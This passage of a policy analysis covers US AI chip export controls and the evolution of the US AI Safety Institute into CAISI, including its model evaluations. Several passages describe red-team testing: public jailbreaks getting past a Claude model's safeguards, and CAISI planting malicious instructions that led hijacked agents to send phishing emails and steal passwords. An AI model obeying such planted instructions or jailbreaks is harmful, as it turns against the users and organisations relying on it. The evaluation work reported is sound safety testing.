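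The Diffusion rule remained law long after BIS announced that it would not enforce it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office whether the announcement counted as a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the decision not to enforce did count. The Commerce Department had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion, and had acknowledged that the Diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring a rule that was still law.

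This caused confusion about China too, because the Diffusion rule had also restated some older restrictions. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap in enforcement. Trump officials disputed that the gap had existed.

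### The search for a replacement

In February 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) quotes the government's earlier description of its plan as a "more streamlined framework". The Commerce Department denied reports that BIS was bringing back the Diffusion rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

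BIS removed most of the Diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, through the remote-access rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Morrison Foerster explains that the new rule abolished the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions. The new rule did not restore the worldwide caps.

The new rule requires a licence for chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or:

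12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That many H100s, running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers foreign access to far less computing power than is needed to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Data centres that already provided more than this amount have 90 days to obtain a licence.

BIS also restored older licence requirements for some groups of countries and added new ones for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert chips. All five had been in the Diffusion rule's middle group. Qualifying buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the result as significantly more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres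 abroad.

In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the hardware "super intelligence" chips and servers. It described the danger as foreigners using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, and mentioned no danger from superintelligent AI itself.

Biden's and Trump's officials disagreed sharply about how to treat partner countries, but they used similar tools. The 2025 and 2026 rules both measured chips by total processing performance and classified buyers by the location of their parent company, and the 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS's habits can't fully explain the similarity, because officials outside BIS wrote the 2026 rule. Export law is a more likely explanation, since anyone who uses it has to decide which foreigners may have American technology.

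## The AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the same department

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the closest comparison to BIS. It was also part of the Commerce Department and operated under Presidents Biden and Trump, but its parent agency, NIST, develops measurements and voluntary standards and has no power over AI companies. If BIS's law and habits explain why US AI policy turned toward rivalry with China, AISI should have turned that way much less under the same presidents.

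### Founding, money and first tests

The Biden administration launched AISI in November 2023, within days of the executive order on AI. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* gives AISI's initial budget as $10 million and its consortium's membership as more than 280, including the major AI developers. The budget was still $10 million a year in November 2026, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. BIS's budget for fiscal 2026 was more than 23 times AISI's.

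AISI could test a company's model only if the company agreed. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. AISI then ran its first joint test with the British institute, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers assessed the model's skill in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. These got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

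This test concerned an American product that might hurt people no matter who used it, and AISI published the unflattering result. BIS had asked developers about the same kind of danger in its 2024 survey, but it was legally required to keep their answers secret.

AISI still worked closely with the security agencies. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. One aim, according to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, was to "strengthen American leadership in AI innovation". Competitive language had therefore reached the institute before Trump returned to office, though its published tests were still of American models.

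### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that made AISI the government's main point of contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. AISI had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release for the ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and to behave maliciously without human direction. Biden assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA and tests for nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department. If tests showed that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the developer could ignore the advice.

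By the end of 2024, the Commerce Department had divided its work on American models between two agencies. NIST and its institute, AISI, worked out how to test models, and BIS could demand the results of developers' own tests. Neither agency could stop a release on safety grounds.

AISI and BIS overlapped a good deal in subject and differed more in what they had the power to do. Biden's 2023 order gave the department both the reporting duty and the work on test methods, and BIS had to ask about models escaping human control. AISI spent much of its effort on weapons and hacking. These assignments don't fit very well with the idea that safety questions went to AISI because BIS already handled security, which would have left BIS, the agency with real powers, free to concentrate on China.

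### From AISI to CAISI

AISI outlasted Biden's 2023 order, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its heading. MeriTalk quoted Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and his promise that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

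Much of the job stayed the same. CAISI remained industry's main contact for testing, the role Biden's memorandum had given AISI. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the centre would stay inside NIST and work with other Commerce bureaus. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the change and, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

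The centre's list of aims only partly supports him. The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks to national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the centre's latest name. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples don't include loss of human control, which Biden's order had named.

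The other aims are largely about foreign competition. The centre assesses American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It looks for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. It is also supposed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The president's appointees gave this openly competitive mission to a civilian standards body, though no export statute required it.

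### Testing DeepSeek

Under Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, CAISI was to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The first evaluation, published on 30 September, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

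NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks. It also reports that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

The differences in security were larger. CAISI tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, by planting malicious instructions in material the agents would read. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.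 DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Lutnick presented this as a victory, saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His language was as combative as anything in BIS's chip rules, even though the agency he was speaking for had no export controls to justify.

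The tests themselves are harder to dismiss as propaganda. A company that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to care how easily an attacker can hijack the agent, wherever the model comes from. AISI had also tested Claude's resistance to jailbreaks before anyone told it to compare models from different countries. The government was clearly still using the skills of a safety institute, but it had given them a different purpose.

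### Later evaluations and the eight-month gap

CAISI went on to test other Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Model and date of publication | Capability | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks |
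| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier | Hard to hijack, but willing to help build cyberattacks |

The test of Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how far the centre had moved from ordinary safety work. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model's answers matched Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. It also reported that in the model's first month, users downloaded it only a tenth as often as they had downloaded DeepSeek's R1. Download figures are useful to a government that wants the world to use American AI, but they are little help in judging whether a model is dangerous.

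The eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro rests on a method from exam statistics, which CAISI explains in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The method treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted the abilities into scores, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the odds were higher for GPT-5.5 by a factor of:

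10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. The DeepSeek model's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

That gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. On CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and nearly matched GPT-5.5. It fell far behind on hacking challenges (32 percent against 71), abstract puzzles (46 against 79) and a private test of rewriting software in other programming languages (44 against 78). CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, and a different weighting would have changed the gap in months.

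Outsiders can't rerun the private test, but developers can't train their models on it either, and CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Its estimate is therefore probably more reliable than DeepSeek's, though the eight-month figure is less precise than it sounds.

CAISI also published results that didn't favour American companies. V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most comparable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. CAISI tried public hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. The centre would probably have left these findings out if it had only been producing material for Lutnick's speeches.

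### What the evaluations left out

The main weakness of this programme is its choice of models to evaluate. The Action Plan called for published evaluations of Chinese models, so American models appeared mostly for comparison. But the GLM-5.2 assessment itself contains evidence that American models had the more dangerous capabilities. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

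CAISI had arranged for the American companies' external safeguards to be off during this test, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers would have had more requests blocked. In its tests of safeguards, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

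Another problem with comparing safeguards this way is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its tendency to refuse, as CAISI acknowledged. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 therefore understate how easily a determined person could misuse the model. A closed model's safeguards matter more because its developer keeps control of them, which is a reason to publish tests of American models as well.

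A simpler objection to the political tests is that CAISI measured agreement with the Chinese government's claims but reported no similar measure for any other government's, though a buyer might reasonably want to know about both.

### New agreements and fewer reports in 2026

In May 2026, the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that CAISI had kept testing models, though people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. TRAINS had grown to more than ten agencies by then.

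But the centre's independence was already in doubt. In April, the White House had removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. It also reports that the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website in May without explanation. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported. The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

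In a June order on voluntary testing, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gave important tasks to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. By August the NSA, a spy agency, had a key role in the testing and was doing some of the work that Biden had given to a civilian institute. It wanted access to every model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

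The administration also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that publication was paused while officials carried out the new order. It described a fight within the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

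NIST still published two assessments during the pause, both of Chinese models. It released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July (NIST, 2026). Six days later it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of Moonshot's newer model. Two reports are too few to establish that this was a policy, but if officials allowed publication only about foreign systems, Americans would learn more from their government about the faults of Chinese AI than about the models most of them use.

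Some politicians wanted a stronger centre. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House about the publication halt. His case for openness was partly competitive, since his office argued that more published research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In the same week, a House committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and defines "foreign adversary" among its terms (House Science Committee, 2026).

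Trump said in September that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence". He also backed self-regulation by the industry and promised to keep America's lead over China, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). CAISI then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared this would let officials soften or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

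Less visible safety work continued. In October, the testing company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark developed with the centre under an agreement from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on chemistry, a subject the government chose, whose answers someone could use for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They often recognised that a question was risky but answered it anyway, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This is recognisably the work AISI was set up to do, and it didn't depend on the nationality of the models.

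### The same turn in two agencies

AISI and CAISI had much the same parent agency, skills and lack of power, but the president changed between 2024 and 2025. AISI published tests of an American model's safeguards under Biden, while under Trump CAISI published rankings of Chinese models against American ones. The habits of licensing officers can't explain that change, and neither can export law, because CAISI didn't work under it.

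The comparison therefore counts against the idea that putting compute governance in BIS was the main reason for the rivalry framing. When a president wanted to compete with China, a standards body quickly took up that aim too. The word "safety" also lost favour outside the United States. Britain, without a BIS to push it in that direction, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

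But the type of agency still seems to have shaped its work. When CAISI was told to focus on foreign rivals, it tested how their models behaved, including whether attackers could hijack them and what crimes they would help commit. BIS, by contrast, counted chips and classified buyers. CAISI's methods would work just as well on American models if a later president wanted to publish the results, but BIS's licensing system would still apply only when a foreign party was involved.

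The comparison's one serious limit is that both agencies answered to the same Commerce Secretary, in a department that exists largely to promote American business. A testing body in the Department of Health, for example, might have resisted the new mission or never received it. AISI's history can separate the effect of export control from that of the president, but it can't rule out an influence from the Commerce Department as a whole.

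### Expertise in one agency, power in another

Critics of BIS's role can reasonably reply that AISI may have been easy to redirect because it was weak, and that it was weak partly because the department's binding powers over AI were in BIS. An institute with the power to require developers to submit their models would have had a larger budget, a legal duty and perhaps supporters in Congress. This fits Transformer's criticism that the American system for vetting models has little influence over what happens to them.

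The budget and the missing statute are real weaknesses, but moving BIS's powers to AISI wouldn't have fixed them. Those powers let the government ask for test results but not block a model, and BIS wasn't using them on AI developers for most of the period in which the centre weakened. The White House removed the director and stopped the reports, and it could have done the same to an agency with more authority. Voluntary testing also has an advantage, since companies may show more to an agency that can't punish them.

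The critics' point is much stronger when the government wants to restrict a model, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On 12 June, BIS sent Anthropic a letter requiring licences to export either model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

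The June letter went further in practice than the Diffusion rule, which had not restricted online access. It took a frontier model off the market within a day or so, which CAISI could never have done. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the NSA also lost access to the Mythos version it was using. Officials first let around 100 organisations return to Mythos 5, then withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick said BIS had evaluated the risk of diversion.

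The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a chaotic ban on foreigners and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The government may have had good evidence that foreign adversaries were about to misuse the models. But if the worry was that Fable 5 could help carry out cyberattacks, an American criminal was as dangerous as a foreign one. Yet the letter restricted Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

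## Chip sales to China under the second Trump administration

By June 2026, when BIS restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, it had approved the sale of almost 880,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. President Biden's officials had refused nearly all such sales. President Trump's officials tightened the rules in April 2025, then loosened them twice within a year. The bureau and its main statute stayed the same throughout, so the reversals are a good test of how much BIS influenced the policy.

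### The H20 and the 15 percent deal

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after BIS tightened its chip limits in October 2023. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing score was:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's processing performance is less than half of the 4,800 limit BIS set in 2022. But the chip has a lot of fast memory, which makes it better at running finished models than at training new ones, so Chinese companies with millions of users had good reason to want it.

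On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send H20 chips to China. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which was one of BIS's arguments in 2022. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for inventory it could no longer sell.

In mid-July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all. Neither the chip nor the risk officials had cited in April had changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get hooked on American technology, and that the sales were part of a trade deal to obtain rare-earth magnets from China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

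In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Lawyers doubted that the deal was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. The payment also had little to do with the purposes of the Act, because it did not affect whether the chips would help China's army.

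The deal raised very little money. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over suspected backdoors in the H20 and then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, Trump said he had told President Xi Jinping that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the United States. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H200's processing score is about 15,800, the same as the H100's and more than six times the H20's.

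The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026. BIS said in its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that Trump had allowed the sales "to strengthen national security". Officials had previously refused almost every application for such chips. They would now consider each one on its merits if the chip scored below 21,000 and its memory speed was below a set limit.

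That score was more than four times the 2022 limit. The rule named AMD's MI325X alongside the H200, and at 16-bit speed the AMD chip scores:

1,307 × 16 = 20,912

BIS seems to have set the new threshold just above a product it meant to allow, much as it had set the old one just below the A100 to block that chip.

Applicants had to show that the exports wouldn't reduce the supply of chips to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer had procedures for compliance and for screening its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The conditions didn't require anyone to say what model the buyer planned to train or how it would test that model.

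The testing condition also helped the government collect its 25 percent. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so sending them to an American laboratory made them imports, which the president can tax. Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on them the day after BIS published its rule. The tariff avoided the most obvious legal objection to the H20 deal.

### How many chips reached China

BIS normally keeps licence applications secret. On 19 November 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. According to Inquisitr's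 *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 percent.

EconoTimes listed approvals for seven Chinese companies and their subsidiaries, which make up roughly two-thirds of the total:

| Chinese buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
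| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

The repeated 75,000 suggests that officials set a ceiling for each buyer and supplier. That is still a great deal of computing power. If ByteDance put 75,000 H200s in one cluster and ran them at 40 percent of their maximum speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in:

10^26 ÷ (75,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3,300,000 seconds, or about 39 days

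Biden's 2023 order had required American developers to report models trained with more than that amount of computation. If all 879,868 chips were H200s, the number approved for China in six months would be more than 17 times what the abandoned Diffusion rule would have allowed Switzerland by default over three years.

Four of the approved buyers (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD) are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, so not every approval shows BIS ignoring the Pentagon. But the January rule relied on companies' own screening to separate China's commercial buyers from its military ones, which BIS had argued in 2022 that nobody could do reliably.

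Approvals are a poor guide to what China received. In February, an enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). BIS's tables of 11 May marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

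China's import controls were one obstacle to the sales. ByteDance and Tencent took their first known deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Much of it was meant for Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run the chips (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). By late November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it still held licences.

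These figures leave out smuggled chips and chips Chinese companies rented abroad. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The number of licensed H200s in the country is therefore a lower bound on the advanced American computing power available to Chinese developers.

### Who made the decisions

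Trump himself made the main decision, to allow H200 sales to China, and announced it five weeks before BIS had a rule to carry it out. His advisers disagreed about China, but licensing officers are unlikely to have persuaded him to allow the sales.

Some officers may have wanted to move more slowly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Kessler sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. If these accounts are accurate, a political appointee set aside the bureau's routine to get chips to China, even though exporters to allied countries had recently faced long delays.

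Investigators may have faced similar pressure. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reported that after Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, Commerce investigators looking into smuggling had to clear any contact with the company through him. The department hasn't said who gave that instruction, and YAC News is a little-known outlet, so this is weaker evidence than the licence records.

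The most detailed account of a decision concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Citing six senior sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted carrying it out.

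On 5 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room about the delay. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer sided with Bessent. The group then went to the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". Trump phoned Elon Musk, who favoured the controls, and told his officials to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to come back with some options.

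Most of these sources seem to have been on the side that opposed Lutnick, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted him. Some of the delay may also have happened because Lutnick persuaded Trump to wait, not because he ignored an order. One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had previously met the president in private to change his mind.

The events that followed fit the account fairly well. On 16 November, BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips, which Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described as the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia and Huang. BIS credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency and suggests that someone wanted the public to know who had insisted on it. A week later, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore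 and Thailand on the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

More than six months had passed since Trump's first approval. Critics asked whether Lutnick's friendship with Huang and ties to Chinese companies had weakened the department's oversight (CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026)). The delay doesn't prove they did, since an official who sincerely believed that selling chips was good policy might also have stalled.

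### Denial, dependence and trade

Biden's officials blocked chip sales to China to limit its computing power. Trump's officials gave the same reason for the H20 ban in April 2025 and still give it for restricting Blackwell chips. Of the competing arguments, this one is the easiest to test, because a chip that stays out of China can't train a model there.

The case for selling chips to China is that it keeps China dependent on American suppliers. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that sales of less powerful chips discourage China from developing its own. When a Chinese company buys H200s, Huawei loses a customer, and engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. A president could also later threaten to cut off the supply, a threat that wouldn't work if China made all its own chips.

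Selling chips to China is still a strategy of rivalry. People who want to deny China chips and people who want to sell them both judge a sale by its effect on America's lead. They disagree about whether China would gain more from having the chips or from learning to make them. Sullivan had wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in the technology itself. Under Huang's approach, the US would give up some of that lead in return for a larger share of the market.

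Making China dependent on American chips also requires China to cooperate. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and then rationed imports of the H200, and James reported that Chinese-made chips had taken over the market in the meantime. The Chinese government apparently understood the strategy and declined to become dependent. The sales may have come too late, after the 2022 controls had convinced China that American supply was unreliable, but that would explain why the policy failed while giving little reason to expect it to work now.

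The trade-bargaining argument treats chips as one more thing to exchange. Lutnick linked the H20 to magnets and later opposed controls because they might restart a trade war. An official who thinks this way can settle with China, unlike one who wants the largest possible lead and so always has a reason to refuse. This was the least rivalrous argument anyone in the administration made, but it also makes the controls look negotiable, which weakens the claim that they protect the country from a grave danger.

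The advocates of tighter controls did not all oppose sales either. On 20 November, two weeks after the Oval Office meeting, Bessent said the government needed no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips (ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). He disagreed with Lutnick mainly about chips that reached China without permission.

None of these arguments was about AI safety, though an official could have made a safety case for either policy. Refusing to sell might leave fewer companies able to build dangerous models. Selling might give Washington something to withdraw if Chinese developers ignored a safety agreement, an advantage that in 2022 one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had worried about losing. BIS's licence conditions dealt with the supply of chips to Americans, the identity of buyers and the performance of the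 hardware. BIS could also have required buyers to test any model they trained above a given size, but it did not.

### Attempts in Congress to bind the bureau

Many members of Congress concluded that they couldn't rely on the executive to restrict sales. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators removed it in December. The January rule's condition about American customers partly overlaps with the bill, but BIS can change its rule whenever a president asks.

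On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's H200 announcement, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. His draft, which borrowed a procedure from arms sales, would require the government to notify Congress before letting a company sell an adversary any chip at least as capable as the H20, and would give lawmakers 30 days to respond (Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025)). Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, despite opposition from a prominent figure in the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In June he filed a text with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would add a section on chips to the Export Control Reform Act.

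Senator Banks got a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that he had signalled his support for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include three bills in the final package and expected to release it within days. None of the three was law by 4 December.

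| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls |

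The OVERWATCH Act would limit BIS's discretion the most. Under current law, a president can have BIS quickly reverse its policy on a chip. If the bill passes, he would need Congress to change the law to allow Blackwell sales to China during the ban, and Congress could vote to block H200 sales. The sponsors are therefore trying to make the policy more rivalrous than BIS has made it on its own. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that BIS keeps Washington focused on competition with China.

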